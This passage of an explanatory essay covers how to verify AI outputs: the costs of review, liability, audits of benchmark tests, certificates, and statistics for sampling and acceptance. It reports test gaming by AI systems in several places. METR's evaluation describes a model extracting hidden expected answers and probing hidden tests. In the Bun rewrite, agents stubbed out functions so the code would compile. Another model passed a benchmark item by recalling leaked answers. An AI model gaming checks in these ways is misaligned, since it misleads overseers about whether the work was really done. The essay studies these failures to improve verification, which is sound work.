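| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o produced drafts fastest but would have slowed the experts down, because they would have spent 109 minutes reviewing each draft and discarded seven out of eight. With GPT-5's generation time, generating and reviewing a draft takes 113.5 minutes, and doing the task without one takes 404. Trying the model once therefore saves time only if the expert can use more than about 28% of drafts. Lijo points out that review also limits the gain from better models. Even if every draft were usable, the expert could work at most 3.56 times as fast.

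The one-try estimate is probably too low in some respects. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that an expert redoes every draft the graders did not prefer, but graders most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable, though worse than the expert's. They also leave out the time needed to review the expert's own work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) measures the same 220 tasks more directly, by recording how long experts using AI spend prompting, monitoring, reviewing and correcting it.

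In another respect the estimate is too favourable, because it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, which is up to 1.8% of all its drafts. Trying GPT-5 once saves about $54 per task. If reviewers missed one in ten of the catastrophic drafts, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed draft would cancel that saving.

Counting errors also changed the result of an experiment on consultants that Lijo reanalysed. On a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per answer but made 24.5 more errors per hundred answers, so using AI saved time overall only if correcting an error took less than about 47 minutes.

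The time needed to check a task, relative to the time needed to do it, varies greatly. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, a tool that copies fields from documents can be worth using even if a person reviews all its output, because checking a field is much quicker than finding it. A tool that makes judgements may not be worth using under full review, because checking a judgement can take nearly as long as making it.

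### When the estimates are unreliable

The error rate is often the hardest quantity to estimate, and underestimating it is usually worse than overestimating it. In Lijo's model, someone who underestimates the error rate tenfold loses almost five times as much as someone who overestimates it tenfold, provided errors are common enough to justify checking in either case.

He also tested the effect on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another AI system. He told the reviewer that looking up a figure took 3 minutes and that a missed error would lead to 10 hours of losses. When he correctly told it that 30% of briefs contained an error, it checked everything and missed nothing. When he instead told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up no figures in 29 of 40 briefs, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to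 135 minutes of later losses per brief. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 briefs, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment used only one reviewer model and gave it these times in its instructions, so it is weak evidence about how people behave.

An error rate can also change while people are relying on it. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) describes how this can happen when an AI system searches for new results, such as mathematical proofs, and a checker filters them. Suppose the checker accepts every valid result and 1% of invalid ones. If 100 of the first 1,000 candidates are valid and new, it accepts 9 errors alongside 100 discoveries. Once the system has found the easy results, perhaps only 5 in 1,000 candidates are valid and new, and the same checker accepts about 10 errors alongside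 5 discoveries.

Rare but enormous losses are difficult because nobody can measure the error rate by counting past errors. Suppose an error would cost €100 million and a check catches 80% of such errors. The check is worth up to €80 if the chance of an error is one in a million, but only up to €8 if the chance is one in ten million. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing €10 million as no worse than a certain loss of €100,000, although losing €10 million could bankrupt a small company. Such a company may do better to limit its possible loss, or to use AI only for actions it can undo.

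Checks that share the AI system's weaknesses catch fewer errors than their accuracy on ordinary cases suggests. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI workers who vote on an answer and a verifier that can replace their verdict with its own. In one of its settings, each worker is wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases, but 90% of the time in the one case in ten where something misleads them all. The majority is then wrong in about 11.8% of cases. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time in every case would cut this to 2%. But if the same problem always misleads the verifier too, it is also wrong in 11.8% of cases, so checking every answer doesn't reduce the error rate. A company that had tested this verifier only on ordinary cases would still measure its accuracy at 98%.

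### Liability and the incentive to check

A company usually counts only the losses it will bear. Suppose an AI system's mistake would cost a customer €4,900 and the company €100. If a check costs €10 and catches 80% of errors, the company breaks even on checking at an error rate of 12.5%, but the company and customer together break even at 0.25%. At an error rate of 3%, the company would not check, although each €10 check would prevent an average of €120 in losses.

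Making the company pay for the customer's loss would remove the difference, but it would also affect the AI system's developer. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares the two possibilities in a theoretical model. An operator uses an AI system to decide whether to do something profitable that might harm other people, such as building to a new design. He can pay to check whether the system's recommendation rests on false information, though the check can miss it. The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy, and the operator cannot observe her choice.

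If the operator is liable for harm, he has the right incentives, from society's point of view, both to supervise the AI system and to decide whether to go ahead. Making the developer liable distorts the operator's incentives, because the developer pays for the harm if the operator fails to check. But liability is also the developer's only reason to invest in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability is better only when getting operators to supervise is critical. Once AI systems are accurate enough to use without supervision, developer liability is better because it gives developers a reason to make them even more accurate.

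Developer liability can make operators use AI too little. An operator who expects to have little reason to supervise the AI may avoid using it for fear that an error will damage his reputation. AI can also become less accurate when people get better at supervising it. De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which operators escape liability only if they supervise. This rule leaves fewer situations in which operator liability is best, but courts would need to be able to establish whether the operator had supervised.

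Operators may not have enough money to pay for the harm they cause. A company with €1 million in assets has little financial reason to distinguish between an error that would cost others €2 million and one that would cost others €200 million.

### Repeated checking by later readers

An AI output often has many readers, and each of them may need to check it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) describes this problem in scientific publishing. To check whether a paper's claims are valid, a reader has to find the evidence for each claim, work out the unstated assumptions and test whether the evidence supports the claim. The next reader has to repeat this work because the paper does not show what the first reader did.

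Suppose 200 people each spend 30 minutes checking a report, or 100 hours in all. If the author spent five hours linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions, and this cut each reader's check to five minutes, the total would fall to about 22 hours, including the author's time. Ma proposes that authors publish such a record, which he calls a blueprint, alongside the paper, and has built a prototype. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes that readers also attach the results of their checks to a particular claim in a particular version of a paper.

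The author does this work and the readers benefit from it, so authors may do too little of it unless journals or customers insist. If two hundred readers all rely on one person's check, they will also share that person's mistakes, and will probably miss errors that they would have found between them by checking independently. Shared evidence therefore saves the most effort when a reader can confirm it quickly, for example by opening a link to the exact passage that supports a claim.

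### Verification as the scarce input

If AI makes work much cheaper to produce but checking stays expensive, checking will make up a larger share of the cost of using AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that human ability to verify AI's work will become the main limit on economic growth.

In their model, companies automate a task when an AI system can do it for less than a human's wage. They can afford to verify the result when human checking costs less than the task's verification budget. The cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge increase. The cost of verification is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result was right, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code will not compile, but an investor may wait years to learn whether backing a company was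 a mistake.

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that humans can verify affordably. The gap does not show how much automated work goes unverified, because that depends on how much the two sets of tasks overlap. For example, if AI can do 70% of tasks and humans can verify 60%, the gap is 10 percentage points, but AI could do anywhere from 10% to 40% of all tasks without humans being able to verify them.

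Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because AI is taking over the routine tasks that teach junior workers to check others' work, and because experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them. Companies will still have an incentive to deploy AI where nobody can afford to verify it, since they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues accept that companies can use AI to check AI at a cost that falls towards zero, but they warn that systems with the same architecture will share blind spots.

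The strongest objection to this argument is that it makes verification scarce partly by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as verification only if nobody has yet reduced it to a measurement. Once a check can be automated, as with a software test, they reclassify it as execution. However much checking machines take over, what remains as verification in the model will therefore always need human time.

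Some verification, in the ordinary sense of the word, is starting to require much less human work. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a researcher reports directing AI agents for five weeks to produce software and a processor design, with a small program checking the proofs and no human reviewing them. He reports that no incorrect proof passed the check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI verifier that filters out invalid mathematical solutions while rejecting few valid ones, which leaves experts with less to read.

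Both examples come from fields with unusually precise standards of correctness, and the first is one person's account of his own project. Even there, the researcher had to decide what the proofs should establish. Ma cites tests in which automated tools missed most of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts. The objection is therefore much stronger for mathematics and software than for work whose results take years to appear. More computing power could make it easier for the bank's credit officer to check last year's cargo-bike sales, but she would still have to wait until 2028 to find out whether demand had lasted.

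## Checking a single output: sources, recomputation, tests and certificates

Once a check looks worth the effort, the user has to pick one that suits the claim. The main options for a single output are to open the sources it cites, recompute its figures another way, run tests on it, or verify a certificate, which is extra evidence supplied with an answer that makes the answer quick to check.

| Method | What the checker needs | What a pass establishes | What it can miss | Rough cost |
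|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the source | The citation and access to the work | The work exists and supports the claim | Mistakes in the work itself, and other works that disagree | Minutes per citation |
| Recomputation | Data and a method that did not produce the original figure | Two routes agree | Mistakes in anything both routes use | Minutes to hours |
| Tests | The program, and inputs with known correct results | The program behaved correctly in those cases | Untested cases and requirements | Seconds to hours of computing, once people have written the tests |
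| Certificate | The answer, the certificate and a rule for checking it | The stated property holds | Whether the user needs that property | Often less than a second on a computer |

### Sources

A reader can check whether a cited work exists, whether it says what the output claims, and whether the work itself is correct. A single check may answer only one of these questions.

On 9 April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy proceedings of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later it told Judge Martin Glenn that the motion contained errors, including AI hallucinations. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that AI tools had invented some citations and misquoted real authorities. The firm's list of corrections had dozens of entries.

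Looking up each case in a legal database would probably have exposed the invented ones in a minute or two each. It would not have exposed misquotations or misdescriptions of real rulings. To find those, someone has to open the judgment and compare it with the motion. Even an accurate quotation may come from a decision that a higher court has since overruled, so a lawyer also has to check whether the case is still good law.

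A policy that requires checking is weak evidence that anyone checked. Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to check all AI-generated work independently, and its training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Wilbur reports that the lawyers did not follow these rules and that the firm's ordinary citation check also missed the errors in their work, which the opposing law firm found.

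News coverage of the case includes a real source that is wrong. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* attributes the words "We deeply regret that this has occurred" to Glenn. But Glenn is the chief judge to whom the letter was addressed, and its author was Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). An AI summary that repeated the mistake and cited the article would pass a check that the article exists and contains the statement, so a checker would have to read the letter to find the error.

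UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules: filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites a finding by Magesh and colleagues that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% even though they retrieve documents before answering. Retrieval makes an invented case less likely, but a tool can still misstate what a real case decided.

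Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court cases involving AI-hallucinated material. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). The total was 1,545 on 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,184 on 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). The database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The number of filings with fake citations must be higher, since courts and opponents do not notice all of them.

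### Recomputation

Vaquill's total comes from a company's blog, but a reader can check it against the earlier counts. The database grew by 855 cases in the 170 days before 4 June, or about 5.03 a day. At that rate it would have reached about 2,189 cases by 10 October, 128 days later, which is within five of Vaquill's figure. The agreement makes a misprint unlikely, but it isn't evidence that Charlotin classified the cases correctly, because every number in the calculation comes from his database.

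Recomputation can miss an error in an input that both calculations share. Suppose the manager at the brake company checks the AI summary's figure of €1.2 billion for cargo-bike sales by multiplying a trade association's count of 240,000 bikes by an average price of €5,000. She gets the same total, but the AI system used the same count, which includes 40,000 bikes that shops have not yet sold. Customers actually spent €1 billion.

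Manufacturers' accounts could give her a better second way to calculate total sales. If the three largest manufacturers made bikes that sold for €600 million, and they have 60% of the market, total sales were €1 billion. But the 60% figure also appears in the AI summary, so she needs to get it from another source to avoid using one unverified claim to test another.

When two methods give different answers, at least one answer is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. The manager would have to compare the inputs one at a time until she found the unsold bikes. This can take much longer than the recomputation itself, which can take five minutes.

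### How test suites go wrong

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A collection of such tests, called a test suite, can pass code with a fault that no test covers. It can also reject correct code if a test checks for something the task did not require.

Suppose the brake company asks an AI system for a program that gives free delivery on orders of €500 or more. A program that wrongly charges for delivery at exactly €500 would still pass tests with orders of €100 and €1,000. A correct program whose error message is "This order is not valid" would fail a test that checks for the exact message "Invalid order".

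AI developers have relied heavily on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and must write a patch (a change to the code) that fixes the fault. The model does not see the tests that decide whether it has succeeded. Some tests should fail before the patch is applied and pass afterward, and others check that the patch has not broken anything else.

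OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems, and most of these flaws caused the tests to reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three faults. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

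The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones a model often failed. It represents about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could legitimately solve any of them, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so there would be little room left to measure improvement.

A model can also pass a flawed test because it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

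OpenAI then audited 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4% of all 731), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

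This audit also looked for tests that pass incomplete solutions. The engineers found such tests in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents found them in only 4.1%. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so some of its passes are poor evidence of skill.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether patches that pass SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for the projects they were written for. It asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these. They did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. METR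 adjusted for the 68% rate by dividing each model's approval rate by it, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Bad style matters much less to someone who needs a program once than to someone who must maintain it for years, so the test result was closer to adequate for the one-time user.

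The comparison covered only three of the benchmark's twelve projects and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models could not revise their patches after criticism, though human programmers normally can. METR also gave a small set of failed patches to the maintainers, who judged that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of 27 problems. This is far below OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI deliberately audited difficult problems, and a test that would reject some correct solutions may still correctly reject a particular patch.

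### When the model exploits the test

A model can also pass a test by cheating. When METR (2026) tested how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

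| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest, although they all come from the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure is the most useful method for an employer that wants work done within the rules. It may understate the model's ability, because the model might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on legitimately if it had tried. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can obtain a pass by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as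 success under all three methods.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research.

### The Bun port

Tests are much more useful when people have already written a large suite for the behaviour they want. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, had such a suite when its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the translation took 11 days in May 2026, with him directing a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so the account is not independent.

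The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the change added more than a million lines. No one could have read all of it carefully in that time, so Sumner combined several checks. Two separate instances of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the instance that wrote it. The Rust compiler, which rejects many kinds of memory error, reported about 16,000 errors for the AI agents to fix. At first the agents cleared some of these errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but did none of the functions' work, and Sumner had to change the agents' instructions.

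The main check was Bun's existing test suite. Its developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions of the program. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million comparisons. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running and none were being skipped. He also read much of the new code beside the old and tried various commands.

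The new version passed the whole suite on every platform, yet Sumner's team later found 19 faults the translation had introduced. Several came from code that looks almost identical in the two languages but behaves differently. In Zig, an instruction inside an `assert` statement always runs. The translation used Rust's `debug_assert!`, which removes the instruction from the released version. As a result, a feature that updates web pages during development worked in the developers' test version but sometimes broke for users. Another mistake reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit some real projects exceeded.

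After adopting the new code, the team also began testing Bun's parsers (the parts that interpret code and data files) on automatically generated inputs. About 100 billion runs led to roughly 15 more fixes.

The AI work before adoption, including the writing, reviewing and repairs, would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would otherwise have needed a year. A company without a comparable test suite would also have to pay to write one, or accept a much weaker check.

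Willison (2026) checked another of Sumner's claims, that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already used the Rust version of Bun. He searched the program file on his own computer and found Bun version 1.4.0, although the latest public release was 1.3.14. This supports the claim that Claude Code contained an unreleased version of Bun, but the version number alone does not show that it was written in Rust.

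### Certificates

Factoring is a simple example of a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying prime numbers in order will make 22 unsuccessful divisions before reaching 83, but one multiplication confirms the answer, 83 × 97. The difference is much greater for large numbers. In 2020 Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second.

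The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate for the claim that 8,051 is not prime. A reader can check the claim by multiplying them and needs to trust only the multiplication, without trusting whoever found the factors or knowing how they did it. The certificate covers only that claim, so someone who also needs to know that 83 and 97 are prime must check that separately.

In July 2026 an AI system helped find an unusually compact certificate for a famous mathematical result. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first, so the first never sends two different points to the same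 place.

Levent Alpöge, whom Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found using Claude Fable 5. A news report quoted by Human Progress gives its length as 216 characters. The map, as printed in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a point with these three coordinates:

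(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A reader can confirm with school arithmetic that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates come to 0 in the same way. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) to two different points.

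The remaining step is to confirm that the determinant is constant, equal to −2 everywhere, which takes about a page of algebra by hand or a moment with algebra software. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, independently verified the map with a proof checker. The counterexample settles the conjecture in three dimensions, but not in two.

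Another AI result of 2026, the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, was much harder to check. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found an infinite family of arrangements with substantially more such pairs.

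The unit distance conjecture concerns how the number of pairs of points one unit apart grows as the number of points increases without limit. No single arrangement could disprove it, so the evidence had to be a proof covering infinitely many. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI privately asked several mathematicians to verify the model's proof. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, then published a shorter version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The proof section is only about four pages long, but it depends on earlier theorems that most readers could not check, so they have to rely on specialists. By contrast, one person can confirm the Jacobian counterexample without trusting Claude or Alpöge.

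### Is checking easier than producing?

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that many tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, are much easier to verify than to solve. He proposes that how easily AI can be trained to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He says training is easiest when people agree on what counts as a good answer, a check is quick and reliable, a computer can check many answers at once, and the result shows how good an answer is as well as whether it passes. He expects AI to solve every task that is both possible and easy to verify. He also notes exceptions to the asymmetry, such as an essay, which can take longer to fact-check than to write.

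John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people generalize too broadly from problems like factoring, where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Factoring belongs to a large class of problems called NP, whose solutions a computer can, by definition, check quickly, so problems in that class are poor evidence about others. Checking can also be harder than generating. For example, anyone can write a program that runs forever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

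The two arguments are compatible, and the work people give to AI includes tasks of both kinds:

| Task | Checking compared with producing |
|---|---|
| Finding the factors of a large number | Much easier |
| Drawing up a production schedule that meets every deadline | Easier, because a clerk can compare each order with its deadline |
| Finding the cheapest such schedule | Can be just as hard, because the checker must rule out every cheaper one |
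| Translating a program that has a thorough test suite | Easier for the behaviour the tests cover |
| Writing a program with no hidden security flaw | Often harder, because one missed flaw is enough to make the claim false |
| Writing a market summary that leaves out nothing important | Often harder, because the checker must search for what is missing |
| Forecasting demand until 2028 | Easy in 2028, but impossible to settle before then |

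Wei's argument is strongest when the check covers everything the user wants, but the benchmark audits show that checks often miss something. Running SWE-bench's tests is easy, but checking whether they were sound took at least six engineers per problem. A system trained to pass an easy but incomplete check may also learn to exploit the gaps, although METR's observations of GPT-5.6 Sol do not establish that it cheated for this reason.

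Users can sometimes move a task into the easier group by asking for a different answer. The brake company would struggle to confirm that a schedule costing €10,400 is the cheapest possible. But for many scheduling problems, software can also supply a certificate that no schedule could cost less than a certain amount. If that amount is €10,200, a clerk can check the certificate with a small program and confirm that the company is overpaying by at most €200, without searching for a better schedule.

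## Checking a sample: how many items to inspect and what a clean result shows

Checking a random sample can show with little work that an AI system makes few errors across a large batch, but it is a poor way to show that a particular document has none. Suppose the brake company's AI system entered 20,000 orders last year. A clerk who compares 300 randomly chosen entries with the original orders and finds no mistakes has good evidence that fewer than 1% of all the entries are wrong. A credit officer who checks 5 of the 40 claims in a market report and finds no mistakes still knows little about the other 35, and one wrong figure among them could lead to a bad loan.

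Even when an AI system gets few claims wrong, many of its documents can contain errors. If 1% of its claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 33% of its 40-claim reports will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.331).

### What a clean sample shows about a batch

If a share *p* of the entries is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen entries are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would give a clean sample less than a 5% chance. The upper limit is therefore the rate at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

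*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n* unless the sample is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Thirty clean entries give an upper limit of about 10%, and 300 give about 1%.

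| Error rate to rule out | Clean items needed, 95% confidence | Clean items needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The 95% describes how often the method works. If 1% of entries were wrong, a sample of 299 would contain no errors just under 5% of the time. The 95% does not mean that this batch has a 95% chance of having an error rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the clerk knew about the AI system beforehand.

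The size of the batch hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. The clerk needs 299 clean entries whether the batch has 20,000 entries or two million. For a batch of 500 she needs only 225, because that is almost half the batch. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about crime reports. If reports covering 99% of a city's residents include no burglaries, that is much better evidence that there were none than if the reports cover only 10%.

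The formula assumes that the checker finds every error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the clerk catches only 80% of wrong entries, she needs 373 clean entries to rule out a 1% error rate.

False alarms cause more trouble when errors are rare. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates how many positive tests health officials can allow before they declare that a disease has almost disappeared. Suppose a company applies that calculation to 1,000 AI outputs, using a check that catches 80% of wrong outputs and flags 5% of good ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, it can allow at most 46 flags. But a batch with no errors would produce 50 flags on average, so it would usually fail. The company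 would have to recheck the flagged outputs with a better method before counting them as errors.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories have used samples to accept or reject whole batches since the 1920s, when Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling. An inspector examines a fixed number of items and accepts the batch if no more than a set number are defective. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad batch, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one.

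Suppose the brake company considers a batch of orders good if 0.2% of entries are wrong and bad if 1% are. Checking a sample of 299 entries and allowing no errors keeps the consumer's risk below 5%, but the company would reject almost half of the good batches. With a larger sample, it could allow a few errors and reject fewer good batches.

| Entries checked | Errors allowed | Bad batches accepted | Good batches rejected |
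|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 45% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 24% |
| 773 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

The right plan depends on what the company must do after rejecting a batch. It may prefer the smallest sample if it only has to check the remaining entries, but it has good reason to check 773 entries if it would have to cancel a contract with its AI supplier.

The company has to choose the plan before it sees any results. If a clerk finds an error in her first 299 entries and keeps checking until she gets 299 correct ones in a row, she will find such a run in almost any batch that is large enough.

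### Sequential testing

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets an inspector review the results after every item and stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The inspector keeps a running score of how much more likely the results are if the batch is good than if it is bad.

For the same good and bad batches, the clerk starts with a score of 1. A correct entry is slightly more likely to come from a good batch, so she multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. A wrong entry is five times as likely to come from a bad batch, so she multiplies the score by 0.2. She accepts the batch if the score reaches 18.6 (0.93/0.05) and rejects it if the score falls to 0.074 (0.07/0.95). These limits keep the risk of accepting a bad batch at about 5% and the risk of rejecting a good one at about 7%, as in the largest fixed plan.

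She can accept the batch after 364 correct entries in a row, and each error adds about 200 entries to check. Two errors in the first 77 entries are enough to reject it. About 48% of good batches would pass after 364 entries, less than half the 773 in the fixed plan. But she can't know in advance how long the work will take, and some batches could need more than 773.

### What a partial check shows about one document

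Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, examine what a reader learns when a document passes a partial check. In their model a document contains *n* claims. It is either reliable, with no false claims, or unreliable, with *f* false ones. A checker picks *b* claims at random, and the document passes if all of them are correct. The chance that an unreliable document passes is the share of possible samples that contain none of the false claims:

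*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *n*. With 40 claims, 2 of them false, and 5 checked, this simplifies to (35 × 34) / (40 × 39), or about 76%.

Bańka and Chudziak call the probability that a document is reliable, given that it passed, the predictive value of a pass. It is

prior / (prior + (1 − prior) × *q*)

where the prior is the probability that the document was reliable before anyone checked it. If the prior is 50%, a pass raises it only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.763), or about 57%.

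The table shows how many claims a checker must examine for a clean result to give a chosen level of confidence that the document is reliable. It assumes a 50% prior and two false claims in an unreliable document. Bańka and Chudziak give the 80% and 90% figures for documents of 10 and 80 claims, and the rest follow from the same formula.

| Claims in the document | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | 99% confidence |
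|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| 40 | 20 | 27 | 36 |
| 80 | 40 | 53 | 72 |

The number of items to check in a large batch depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the batch's size. But if a document may contain just two false claims, the number of claims to check grows in proportion to the document's length, and high confidence requires checking nearly all of them.

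If accepting a reliable document brings a gain of *V*, accepting an unreliable one causes a loss of *L*, and rejecting it costs nothing, the reader should accept it only when the predictive value of a pass is at least

*L* / (*V* + *L*)

Suppose the bank would earn €50,000 from a loan based on a reliable report and lose €450,000 on one based on an unreliable report. The threshold is 90%, so the credit officer would have to check 27 of the 40 claims. Checking five gives her only 57%, which would be enough only if the possible loss were less than about 1.3 times the gain.

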